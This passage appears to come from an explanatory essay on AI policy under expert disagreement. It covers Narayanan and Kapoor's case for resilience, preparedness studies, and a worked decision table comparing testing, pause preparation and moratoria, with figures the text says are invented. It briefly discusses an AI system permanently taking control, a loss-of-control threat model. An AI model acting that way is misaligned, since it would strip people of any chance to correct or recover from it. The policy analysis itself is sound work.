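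Narayanan and Kapoor take the fear of concentrated power seriously, although they are not pessimists about superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. They argue that such restrictions become harder to enforce as the cost of building a given system falls, and that if everyone depends on a few suppliers, one flaw can affect them all. They also argue that when the restrictions eventually fail, society will have had little practice at defending itself.

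Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a request for a marketing email often doesn't show whether the email will be used for fraud, so improving email filters and security makes more sense than relying on a language model to refuse. Governments can also protect whistleblowers, collect reports of accidents, and hire more technical staff. These measures would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about how fast AI will advance.

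Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience is strongest for misuse and accidents that people can survive. Resilience offers much less protection if the first serious failure is an AI system permanently taking control, because people could not recover. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely, partly because companies have commercial reasons to keep control of their systems, but the experts disagree about how likely it is.

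*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* also objects to restrictions because of whom they would harm. Its example is a ban on the open release of AI models. People and companies who benefit from open models would lose them because of a disputed estimate. A rule requiring the largest developers to report accidents would be much easier to justify to the people it affects.

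Pessimists with different fears can still agree on some measures. Scher and colleagues designed their halt mainly to prevent loss of control, but they point out that it would also reduce misuse and sudden mass unemployment. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) looked for preparations that would help in many different crises. They rated how useful government capabilities would be in cases of loss of control, concentrated power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright, under which containing AI systems already in use ranked highest. The trial was small, covering 13 of 65 capabilities, and the team supplied the ratings itself.

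### Comparing measures

The regulator can compare measures by asking what each achieves if the pessimist is right and what it costs if the optimist is right. Suppose that either the optimist's 0.1% or the pessimist's 50% is the correct risk, and that the stakes are the same as before (a benefit of 1 and a loss of 19). She has three alternatives to letting the system go ahead:

- Reporting and testing uses up 2% of the benefit and stops 30% of dangerous systems before they do harm.
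- Adding preparation for a pause, such as trained inspectors and the legal power to halt a project, raises these figures to 5% and 60%.
- A moratorium removes both the benefit and the danger.

These percentages are invented, but they show how the comparison works:

| Measure | If the optimist is right | If the pessimist is right |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +0.98 | −9.0 |
| Reporting and testing | +0.97 | −6.2 |
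| Testing and preparation for a pause | +0.94 | −3.3 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 0 |

Reporting and testing is better than going ahead if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the pessimist is right, and adding preparation is worthwhile above about 0.9%. But the moratorium is better than testing and preparation only if that chance is above 22%. An official who thinks the pessimist is almost certainly wrong can therefore support the two cheaper measures, but she would have to take the pessimist's estimate much more seriously to support the moratorium.

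Optimists also have a reason to want testing. When Bostrom added safety tests to his model, they increased the expected benefit in all eight scenarios. In four, they also shortened the average wait before launch, because good results gave people the confidence to go ahead. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. Preparing for a pause would make it easier for them to act on bad ones.

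The moratorium's two zeros are its weakest point, because they are correct only if it stops everyone. With an even chance that a rival releases the same system untested, the moratorium would be worth +0.49 if the optimist is right and −4.5 if the pessimist is, which is worse than testing and preparation in both cases. A moratorium that covers only the most careful developers could therefore be a bad choice even for someone who fully believes the pessimist.

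A moratorium that other countries joined and inspectors could verify would do much better, and it would be the best of the four measures if the pessimist is right. But governments can't enforce one until they have located the advanced chips, trained inspectors, and agreed on what those inspectors may see. These preparations would take time, and a government could begin them without first deciding which expert to believe.
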